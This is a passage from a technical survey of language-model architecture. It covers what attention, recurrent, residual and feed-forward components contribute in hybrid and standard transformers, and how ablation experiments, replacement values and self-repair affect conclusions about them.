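The smaller model, about the size of those Bick and colleagues used, lost more than a third of its score with a quarter of its attention layers left. The two experiments used different tests, and other differences between them could explain part of the contrast. Li and colleagues chose whole layers rather than single heads, and each of their distillation runs used at most 700 million tokens, compared with 12 billion for Bick and colleagues.

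Selecting heads rather than layers seems to reduce the attention a model needs on long texts too. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-1.7B, keeping full attention only in the heads that contributed most to retrieval. With full attention in one of every eight heads, the model did as well on long texts as a hybrid with full attention in one of every four layers. That is still six times the share that Bick and colleagues kept.

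### What the recurrent layers contribute

A hybrid's recurrent layers do more than save memory. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which has nearly the same training data and recipe. Li and Merrill calculated both models' loss on each token of the same texts.

The hybrid was better on most kinds of token. In prose, its loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words, such as nouns and main verbs, and 0.024 lower on function words, such as "the" and "of". The advantage nearly disappeared when a token completed a long sequence that had already appeared in the text. It was also smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones. A closing bracket depends on an earlier opening one, which attention can look up directly.

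Artificial tests showed the same division. The hybrid was better at recalling which of two people had a certain role and at tracking which of two things had a certain property, while the transformer was better at choosing the closing bracket or tag, whether the opening one was 32 or 1,024 tokens back.

Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers are better at tracking a changing situation because they update their state in the order of the text. Suppose a program swaps the values of several variables and then uses one of them to pick an item from a long list. A recurrent layer can follow the swaps, and attention can fetch the item. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that, under standard assumptions, a hybrid can solve such a problem in general, while neither a pure transformer nor a purely recurrent model of the type studied can.

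They also compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model with 1 billion parameters each. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had about the same average loss, but they did well on different tokens. On tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than the other two models'. On content words outside repeated sequences, the hybrid did best and the transformer worst.

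*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested trained hybrid models by switching off all their attention or all their recurrent parts, without retraining. Of the models tested, Qwen3.5-0.8B alternates between attention and recurrent layers, while Falcon-H1-0.5B has both side by side in each of its 36 blocks.

| Model | Switched off | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
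|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 7.6 | 48.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 recurrent layers | 268,337 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 attention layers | 625 | 21.4 | 34.1 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 5.6 | 56.8 | 51.2 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Recurrent parts | 295 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention parts | 17.7 | 22.8 | 36.9 |

Both models need both parts. Removing either part reduces MMLU scores to chance, but removing the recurrent part raises perplexity much more than removing the other.

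The Falcon comparison is fairer because it switches off the same number of parts each time and leaves the feed-forward layers in place. In Qwen, Borobia and colleagues skipped whole layers, including the feed-forward step, and skipped three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers. Much of the damage from skipping the recurrent layers may come from losing 18 of the model's 24 layers. When they skipped 18 layers at random, average perplexity was even higher, about 1.7 million.

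Qwen's first layer, which is recurrent, seems especially important. In five trials that each skipped six random layers, perplexity was 204,370 in the one trial that skipped the first layer and averaged about 350 in the others.

### Recurrent layers build the query

Recurrent and attention layers can also work together on a single lookup. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how hybrids retrieve a word from a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood" and "cherry=steel". Their main example, Qwen3.5-9B, has eight groups of layers, each with three recurrent layers followed by an attention layer.

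Zeng and colleagues first cut the model off after each layer in turn. Retrieval was no better than guessing until they included the fifth attention layer, which they call the reader. They then took two prompts that contained the same list but asked about different keys. They copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before the reader, at the last token of the first prompt, into the run on the second prompt. The model then gave the answer to the first prompt's question in 99 per cent of cases. Copying the output of any other recurrent group had no effect.

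Those three layers mainly supply the reader's query. The reader put most weight on the right entry in only about half the prompts when Zeng and colleagues computed the query without those layers, but in every prompt when they computed only the keys without them. Copying the three layers' recurrent state just before the last token switched the answer in 99 per cent of cases, so the state encodes which key the question names.

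A recurrent layer is well suited to this task because it only has to hold one key from a recent question, while the attention cache stores the list.

However, the model doesn't always need this group. Removing it from Qwen3.5-9B reduced the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the answer. Without the corresponding group, accuracy fell to 13 per cent in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less redundancy, and to zero in the 1-billion-parameter Granite-4.0-H.

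Zeng and colleagues found that retrieval accuracy dropped to 1 per cent when they removed the first recurrent group. Replacing the group with one fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, restored accuracy to 100 per cent, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. The group therefore doesn't need to mix information between tokens for retrieval, but it does need to for predicting ordinary text.

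Different hybrids seem to build queries in similar ways. Zeng and colleagues removed the two recurrent groups that direct retrieval in the 7-billion-parameter Granite-4.0-H, which reduced its accuracy to zero. They then inserted the corresponding group from Qwen3.5-9B in both places, using linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy rose to 94 per cent, even though the models use different types of recurrent layer and neither model's own weights were changed. The test lists are short and each answer is a single token, so retrieval from long documents may work differently.

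### How much attention large models keep

Developers usually choose a simple ratio of recurrent to full-attention layers and don't search for individual heads to keep. A common ratio is three to one. All six Qwen3.5 models that Zeng and colleagues examined, from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, use it, and Kimi K3 has a similar ratio. Granite-4.0-H keeps less attention, with four attention layers out of 40. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a Yandex model of the same name that also combines full attention with the recurrent layers of the Kimi models.

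Borobia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives these ratios some support. It compared 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and three to six recurrent layers per attention layer gave about the same recall as a transformer. A developer training a new model can't know in advance which heads will specialize in retrieval, because the ranking by Bick and colleagues requires a trained transformer, so it is reasonable to keep more attention than the model may turn out to need.

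### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax instead increased its use of full attention. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, but its successor M2 uses full attention with RoPE in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) confirmed and explained the change in a post in October 2025, shortly after M2's release.

Sun reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the earlier hybrid looked as good as full attention on standard tests such as MMLU and LongBench. Clear weaknesses appeared only at a larger scale, in multi-hop reasoning, where the result of one step determines what to look up next. The team developed extra tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but could not tell whether it would still match at even larger scales.

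Sun, who led M2's pre-training, also gives practical reasons. Linear attention had less mature software, was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and was harder to combine with two common ways of making models faster: reusing stored results for repeated prompts and having a small model draft several tokens ahead.

MiniMax has not published measurements of the linear-attention hybrid's weakness. The figures in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) come from a different experiment, in which the company tried to convert M2's attention into a mixture of full and sliding-window attention by continuing pre-training in several configurations, for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table compares the full-attention model with a converted one.

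| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several lookups, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt, first direction | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt, second direction | 44.8 | 27.2 |

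Short tests would have shown none of the damage. The results were more mixed after further training on example tasks. The converted model did worse at fixing real software faults (50.2 compared with 54.7) but better on one of two customer-service tests.

Sun attributes the failure to retrieval and induction heads that form early in pre-training and hardly change afterward. Keeping full attention in those heads would require finding them all, which Sun considers nearly impossible. This is a serious objection to relying on ten heads chosen with one artificial task, and Bick and colleagues acknowledge that multi-hop retrieval may depend on heads their test doesn't find. The objection is weaker for models trained as hybrids from the start, such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, because their retrieval heads can develop in the remaining attention layers.

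Theory also suggests that multi-hop retrieval is hard for a model with very little attention. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, to follow a chain of lookups, a block with one full-attention layer and any number of recurrent layers needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. The attention layer can do one exact lookup, and the recurrent layers must do the rest from their compressed state. MiniMax's hybrid had more than one attention layer, so the theorem doesn't directly explain its weakness.

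MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, this time to sparse rather than linear attention. In its M3 model, released by June 2026, each token attends to a small selection of earlier ones. MiniMax says the model has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token.

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe how the selection works. The model divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra set of queries and keys, of length $d$, gives each block $b$ a score for the current token $i$:

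$$s_b=\max_{j\in b,\ j\le i}\ \frac{q^{\mathrm{idx}}_i\cdot k^{\mathrm{idx}}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Each group of heads then applies ordinary softmax attention to 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token, so it attends to at most 2,048 tokens, about 0.2 per cent of a million-token text. Choosing the top 16 blocks has no useful gradient, so a separate loss trains the extra queries and keys to match the attention weights of the main heads. The model uses full attention for the first steps of training so that it doesn't start with randomly chosen blocks.

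Lai and colleagues compared this method with full attention in a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, and sparse attention used 1/28 as much attention computation per token in a million-token text. Sparse attention keeps earlier tokens uncompressed, unlike a recurrent layer, so a head can still retrieve any of them exactly if the selector picks the right block. The selector has to compare each token with every earlier one, so total computation still grows with the square of the text's length, though with a much smaller constant factor.

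## Are residual connections and feed-forward layers needed?

Almost all the models discussed so far, even those without attention, kept residual connections and feed-forward layers. If both are missing, a deep stack of attention layers makes all token representations alike.

### Why repeated averaging makes tokens alike

Without a residual connection, an attention head's weighted average replaces the token's own vector. The next layer then averages these averages, so the differences between tokens shrink. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are the token vectors has rank one when those rows are identical.

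Suppose two tokens have vectors $(1,a)$ and $(1,-a)$, and a head uses these vectors unchanged as queries, keys and values, with no causal mask or division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Each token's score is $1+a^2$ for itself and $1-a^2$ for the other. After the softmax, the first token's second entry therefore becomes $a\tanh(a^2)$, while its first entry stays at 1. The table starts from $a=1$ and gives the first token's second entry divided by its first.

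| Layers | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.879 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.879 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.879 |

The collapse speeds up because similar tokens have similar scores, which makes the attention weights more equal. Once $a$ is small, $a\tanh(a^2)\approx a^3$, so each layer cubes the difference. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, Dong and colleagues prove that

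$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^L)\rVert\le\Big(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\lVert \mathrm{res}(X)\rVert^{3^L}$$

Here $\mathrm{res}(X)$ is what remains of the tokens' vectors after subtracting the shared vector closest to all of them, and $\beta$ is a limit on the size of the weights. The bound guarantees collapse only when the weights and the initial differences are small, but collapse was more widespread in experiments.

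Residual connections let information pass through a head in some layers and bypass the others. In a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, there are $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ routes through exactly $l$ layers. The single route with $l = 0$ bypasses every layer and so preserves the differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues isolated such routes in small trained models. On a memorization task, routes through a single head were over 80 per cent accurate, while long routes did little better than guessing.

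Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse by enlarging small differences between tokens. Yet when Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, the tokens quickly became alike despite the feed-forward layers. The researchers caution that these layers were receiving inputs very different from those in training, and they expect retraining to slow the collapse.

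### Training without residual connections

He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, found that a 36-block transformer without residual connections couldn't be trained in the usual way. Its loss stayed around 7.5 even with normalization layers. They then trained such models successfully by changing how attention starts out. The simplest change replaces the matrix of attention weights $A$ with

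$$\alpha I+\beta A,\qquad \alpha=1,\ \beta=0\ \text{ at the start}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each token at first attends only to itself, so no averaging takes place, and training can then increase $\beta$. He and colleagues acknowledge that this adds a kind of residual connection inside the attention layer.

Their best method, E-SPA, avoids this shortcut. It sets the starting attention weights so that, ignoring the feed-forward layers, the cosine similarity of tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ after block $l$ is $e^{-\gamma_l|i-j|}$. Tokens become more alike with depth but remain distinct. With the recommended final value of $\gamma=0.005$, the similarity is 0.995 for neighbouring tokens and 0.61 for tokens 100 places apart.

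With E-SPA, a transformer without residual connections or normalization matched a standard transformer's training loss on web text after about five times as many steps. Deeper models needed even more steps. After 100,000 steps on Wikipedia text, a 108-block model had a training loss of 3.42, compared with 3.12 for a 36-block model, but after a million steps the losses were 2.21 and 2.20.

He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, recovered the lost speed. They first let each token attend mainly to itself, using

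$$\alpha I+\beta A-\gamma C$$

where $C$ is the attention matrix when all scores are zero. The three factors start at 1, and the scores start at zero, so $A$ and $C$ cancel and only $I$ remains. At this point, a token's vector passes through the value and output matrices of one layer after another. Restricting how far training could change these matrices restored much of the speed.

Removing these matrices almost entirely worked even better. An 18-block model trained on program code had a final loss of 1.178 without them and 1.194 when it could learn them. But when He and Hofmann restored attention's residual connection, learning the matrices gave the better result. Whether a part is useful can therefore depend on which other parts are present.

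The feed-forward layer's residual connection was harder to remove. He and Hofmann solved this by giving attention and the feed-forward layer the same input and adding their outputs:

$$x_i\leftarrow \mathrm{Attn}_i(\mathrm{LN}(x))+\beta_{\mathrm{FF}}\,\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x_i))$$

Because each token at first attends only to itself, the attention term carries its vector forward much as a residual connection would.

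A BERT-like model built from these blocks scored 78.3 on GLUE, compared with 78.9 for the standard design, a difference within the variation between seeds. It had 16 per cent fewer parameters and trained 16 per cent faster. Removing normalization as well made each training step faster, but the model learned slightly less per step. It also produced invalid numbers on some texts when fine-tuning began.

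These results show that a transformer can train well without explicit residual connections if attention preserves each token's own information in another way. But He and Hofmann tested only models with 100 to 300 million parameters, so their experiments don't show whether the simplified blocks work at the scale of current language models.

### Deleting whole layers from a trained model

Residual connections carry the residual stream past a missing layer, so researchers can delete attention or feed-forward layers from a trained model. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the last block of Llama2-7B. Perplexity on books was 7.60 for the intact model, 7.65 without the block's attention layer, 12.35 without its feed-forward layer and 13.37 without either. Deleting the attention layer raised the loss by 0.007 nats, and deleting the feed-forward layer raised it by 0.49 nats.

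Men and colleagues found that most later blocks could be removed one at a time with little harm to performance, but the last one could not. They suggest that its feed-forward layer works with the output matrix to determine the next token.

In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) skipped the last third of one type of layer in Llama 2 7B, without retraining the model. The table gives scores on four question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

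| Skipped | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.1 | 78.6 | 38.8 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| Attention layers | 51.2 | 77.0 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 52.5 |
| Feed-forward layers | 35.1 | 52.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 43.4 |
| Both | 35.2 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 40.3 | 42.1 |

Skipping feed-forward layers lowers the average score much more than skipping attention layers, but the MMLU score falls more when attention is skipped. The 13-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. MMLU is probably an exception because the model uses attention heads to find the letter of the right answer. The comparison is also uneven because a feed-forward layer in Llama 2 7B has about twice as many parameters as an attention layer.

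Feed-forward layers aren't always more important than attention layers. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, Lei, He and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a whole text into one vector for use in a search engine. Their method, taken from *What Matters in Transformers?* (Shwai He and others, 2024), removes the layers that change the direction of the stream least. They cite that earlier paper as evidence that attention layers are easier to remove than feed-forward layers in models that generate text.

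The result was the opposite in the search models. The first column of scores below is for E5-Mistral, which was already trained for search and which Lei and colleagues did not retrain after deleting layers. The second is for Mistral-7B, a language model that they trained for search after deleting layers. Both models have 32 blocks. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the models rank search results.

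| Removed | Finished model, no retraining | Removed before search training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention layers | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 8 feed-forward layers | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 attention layers | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 16 feed-forward layers | 24.7 | 55.3 |

The finished model is useless without half its attention layers, but a model trained for search after the same kind of removal loses only 2.4 points. The finished model's failure therefore reflects how much its remaining layers relied on the missing ones, and is little evidence of how many attention layers the task requires.

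### Multiple-choice tests can hide the damage

Men and colleagues also removed about a quarter of the parameters from several models by deleting the blocks that changed the stream's direction least. They compared this with LaCo, which merges similar layers. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and scores on XSum, which tests how well a model summarizes news articles. Neither method included retraining.

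| Model | MMLU | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, intact | 45.39 | 19.40 |
| Llama2-7B, blocks deleted | 43.96 | 0.67 |
| Llama2-7B, layers merged | 26.45 | 15.64 |
| Llama2-13B, intact | 55.00 | 23.45 |
| Llama2-13B, blocks deleted | 54.69 | 17.59 |
| Llama2-13B, layers merged | 45.93 | 14.45 |

After deletion, Llama2-7B keeps almost all its accuracy on MMLU but can no longer write a usable summary. Merging leaves MMLU accuracy near chance but preserves most of the summarization score. Men and colleagues rank deletion first because it has the higher average over 13 benchmarks, but merging is the better choice for summarization with the 7-billion-parameter model.

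### Removing layers during training

Model Carving, the method of Zheng and Sharma, removes layers while the model is still learning. It rescales each layer's output to the size of the residual stream and multiplies it by a learned gate, which starts at 0.1. An open gate incurs a penalty based on what its layer costs to run:

$$\pi=v\,\ln\!\Big(1+\rho\,\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the layer's share of the computation, $\rho$ is the fraction of the training run remaining, and $v$ is how much lower the final loss would be if the amount of text grew by a factor of $e$. For a fixed $v$, the penalty shrinks during training because less computation is left to save. If a layer lowers the loss by less than about a third of the penalty, its gate shrinks to zero and the program then deletes the layer. Most deletions happen in the first fifth of training.

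On small symbolic tasks, Zheng and Sharma used a looped transformer that runs the same three blocks four times, for a total of 24 layer steps. The gates can remove a layer from one loop and keep it in another.

| Task | Steps kept (of 24) | Accuracy with three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 113 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.998, 1.000, 0.764 |
| Evaluating nested lists (ListOps) | 6, 4, 7 | 0.861, 0.851, 0.868 |
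| Combining up to eight reorderings of five objects | 11, 11, 11 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |

For modular addition, both remaining steps are attention, so this task needs no feed-forward layer. Liu and colleagues also report that attention-only models check balanced parentheses with near-perfect accuracy. The models for the other two tasks kept some feed-forward steps in every run. Zheng and Sharma describe the results as minimal circuits, but the number of steps kept on ListOps varies with the seed, and one of the addition models often gives wrong answers. Zheng and Sharma also set the penalty strength by hand for each task.

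In language models, carving removes both attention and feed-forward layers. A standard transformer that started with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 blocks lost ten attention layers and twelve feed-forward layers, all in the first 12 blocks. Deleting layers from a finished model, by contrast, usually does the least harm in the later blocks. The two findings are compatible because a finished model may depend on what its early layers learned, while a model that loses those layers early in training can learn to do without them.

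Carving also leaves the model with less redundancy. Deleting a typical layer from the carved 2.7-billion-parameter model raised the loss more than five times as much as deleting one from the full model.

The lower loss in standard transformers doesn't come from the removal itself. Model Carving also adds learned connections that let each layer reuse the outputs of earlier layers, and Zheng and Sharma trained control models with these connections but without removal. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text after equal training computation.

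| Starting parameters | Standard | Extra connections only | Carved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 0.926 | 0.920 | 0.922 |
| 370 million | 0.835 | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| 770 million | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.767 |

The extra connections alone give the lowest loss at all three sizes. Carving loses part of that gain, but the resulting model takes 13 to 22 per cent less computation to run. However, a looped model with 370 million parameters did better with carving, with a loss of 0.788 compared with 0.794 for the connections alone.

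Unlike the pruned Llama2-7B, the carved 2.7-billion-parameter model still generates text about as well as the full model. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 30.0 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, while the full model solved 28.4 per cent. It was slightly worse at recalling facts, answering 39.1 per cent of TriviaQA questions compared with the full model's 41.3 per cent.

Whether the advantage grows with scale depends on how long the models train. When Zheng and Sharma chose the best model size for each training budget, a standard transformer needed 1.10 times as much computation to match a carved one at the smallest budget and 1.25 times as much at a budget seven times larger. But when they trained standard transformers on 50 tokens per parameter, the ratio fell from 1.07 at 140 million parameters to 1.03 at 2.7 billion. For looped transformers trained this way, it rose from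 1.33 at 140 million to 1.71 at 1.3 billion. Carving did save a larger share of the resources needed to run larger standard models, rising from 13 per cent at 140 million parameters to 34 per cent at 2.7 billion.

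## How far can a removal experiment be trusted?

Removing a part from a trained model can make the part look more or less important than it is. The resulting damage overstates the part's importance if the value that replaces its output itself disrupts later layers, and understates it if other parts compensate for the removal.

### What to write in place of a removed part

Later layers still expect a vector where the removed output used to be. Researchers mainly use these replacements:

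- zeros
- the part's mean output over many texts
- its output on another text, chosen at random (resampling)
- its output on an edited copy of the same text, for example with other names (a counterfactual)
- the constant vector that does the least harm, found by training.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. They distinguish two kinds of harm. Removal deletes information about the text, but the replacement can also mislead later layers, which they call spoofing. For instance, an output taken from a text about Paris may push the model toward answers about Paris. Their optimal constant is

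$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction and $M(x;a)$ is its prediction when the part always outputs $a$. No other replacement that ignores the text can do less harm on average. The expected loss with a random replacement is an average over fixed values, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

Li and Janson removed each attention head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small in turn, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". The table compares different replacements for the removed part. For the median part, the second column gives the harm from the optimal constant as a share of the harm from each replacement. The third column shows how closely each replacement's ranking of the parts matches the counterfactual ranking, where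 1 is a perfect match.

| Replacement | Optimal constant's harm, as a share | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing a part's output with zeros made the typical part look about nine times as important as replacing it with the optimal constant did, and also changed which parts ranked highest. But researchers must train an optimal constant for every part and fit it to a particular kind of text.

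Zeroing an activation can mislead us about its role. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examines the few entries of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. Setting them to zero raises perplexity enormously. But these entries vary little around their means and act like fixed biases, so the increase shows that the model needs a constant there, not that the entries carry information about the text.

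Zeros can even reverse a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement value $v$ on one scale:

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

To see what setting a neuron to zero does, we can compare its activation on a statement with its activation on a matching statement of the opposite truth value. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ be the second minus the first. An activation can then be written as $m-\lambda\Delta/2$, where $\lambda=1$ gives the original value, $\lambda=-1$ gives the opposite statement's value, and $\lambda=0$ gives a neutral value. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. For the true statement, $m=2$ and $\Delta=-2$, so an activation of zero corresponds to $\lambda=-2$. Setting the neuron to zero therefore sends a stronger signal for "false" than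 the false statement does, rather than erasing the signal for "true".

The choice of replacement value matters less when the removed parts contribute a lot. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed the parts that contributed most to individual predictions, replacing them with zeros, means or resampled values. The share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points across the three methods. Repeating an experiment with a second replacement is an easy way to check whether the result depends on this choice.

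### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, and the wrong one has a score of 3. Two heads can raise the score of the right answer. If the heads are duplicates, each always adds 4. If the second is a backup, the first adds 4, and the second adds 4 only when the first is missing.

| Heads removed | Duplicates: score and probability of the right answer | Backup: score and probability of the right answer |
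|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8, 0.993 | 4, 0.731 |
| Either one | 4, 0.731 | 4, 0.731 |
| Both | 0, 0.047 | 0, 0.047 |

In both cases, removing either head alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing both makes the answer wrong. Removing one of the duplicate heads raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.313 nats, so measuring the loss reveals the duplicates, though not the backup arrangement. A gradient ranking can also miss the backup arrangement if, when the first head is turned down slightly, the backup adds exactly as much as the first head loses. Such overlaps may help explain why Michel and colleagues could remove almost any encoder head alone but far fewer heads together.

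GPT-2 Small is a real example of this arrangement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the task with two names, in which three heads help copy the right name to the output. The right name's score is 2.57 higher than the other's, and removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Removing these along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

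To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, before and after removing the main heads $S$. With $z_A$ for the model's output scores after removing a set $A$, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the size of a change in those scores, head $u$ gets the score

$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

A backup head scores high because its effect grows once the main heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues compared a randomly chosen backup head, from those already known, with a randomly chosen other head, the backup ranked higher 94 per cent of the time. With the best method that used only the intact model, the figure was 67 per cent. However, the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones. Removing other sets of three heads instead gave only about 40 per cent, even though it did similar damage.

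### How much do language models compensate?

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. When they removed a layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Some later attention layers contributed more, and some feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. The model did this even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and an earlier explanation for self-repair.

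Self-repair also occurs when researchers remove single heads on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared how much a head directly adds to the right token's score with how much that score fell when they replaced the head's output by resampling. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the right token's score rose after they removed the head.

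Part of the effect is just arithmetic in the final LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything else. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after removal, and $D$ for the change in the head's direct contribution, the right token's score changes by

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

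Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'=1.02$. Removing the head then changes the score by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$ instead of $-0.5$, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this as a rough figure.

This repairs little, because rescaling also enlarges the scores of rival tokens. A rival with a score of 13 would gain 0.26, leaving the right token's lead at 1.53, only 0.03 higher than without rescaling. Oskin therefore measures the right token's lead over its strongest rival instead of its score. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed during the removal, or at least not replacing the removed part's output with zeros, which tends to change the divisor most.

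Other self-repair may come from later units that were already opposing a signal before it was removed. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of one or two important neurons in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, and 16 reinforced it. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like a backup switching on. Most of the evidence comes from this one task, so it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

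Compensation may also shrink as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) took Pythia models of different sizes and removed a similar amount of the contribution made by heads that retrieve the right name. They then repeated the removal while holding two other groups of heads, backup heads and suppression heads, at their original outputs so that they could not compensate. Suppression heads normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. The table shows how much the right name's lead fell, with negative numbers where it grew.

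| Parameters | Contribution removed | Normal response | Backups held fixed | Backups and suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

The two smaller models fully made up for the removal, but in the largest, about two thirds of the damage reached the output. The output can fall by more than the contribution removed because holding a head fixed also affects later layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the difference between models to suppression, which removes about 25 per cent of the right name's lead in the smallest model but about 5 per cent in the largest. These results come from a single task with fixed sentence patterns, but they suggest caution in applying results from small models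 to large ones.

Self-repair matters less to an engineer who wants to delete a head permanently, since the other parts will compensate in the deployed model too. It is a more serious problem for a researcher who wants to know what the head does in the intact model.

### What fine-tuning can rebuild

Fine-tuning can hide a part's role more thoroughly, because it changes the weights. If the only head that does some job is removed, another head can learn to do it during training. The final loss may be the same as if the removed head had never done anything. Good performance after fine-tuning therefore shows that the model can replace the part, but the original model may still have relied on it.

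Damage measured before any fine-tuning is evidence that the finished model relied on the removed part, although a poor replacement value can inflate it. The damage that remains after fine-tuning is the difference in loss from a copy that kept the part and had the same fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues used this control for LayerNorm. If the loss rises by 0.90 nats at first but ends only 0.07 nats above the control's, the model relied on the part but could largely replace it.

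Researchers can also limit which parts of the model can adapt. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder while pruning encoder heads, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro froze all the weights. A frozen part cannot learn to take over the removed part's function, although existing backups can still compensate.

To see whether a function has moved, one could remove other parts one by one from both the fine-tuned model and the control. If a head matters only in the model already missing a part, it has probably taken over some of that part's function.

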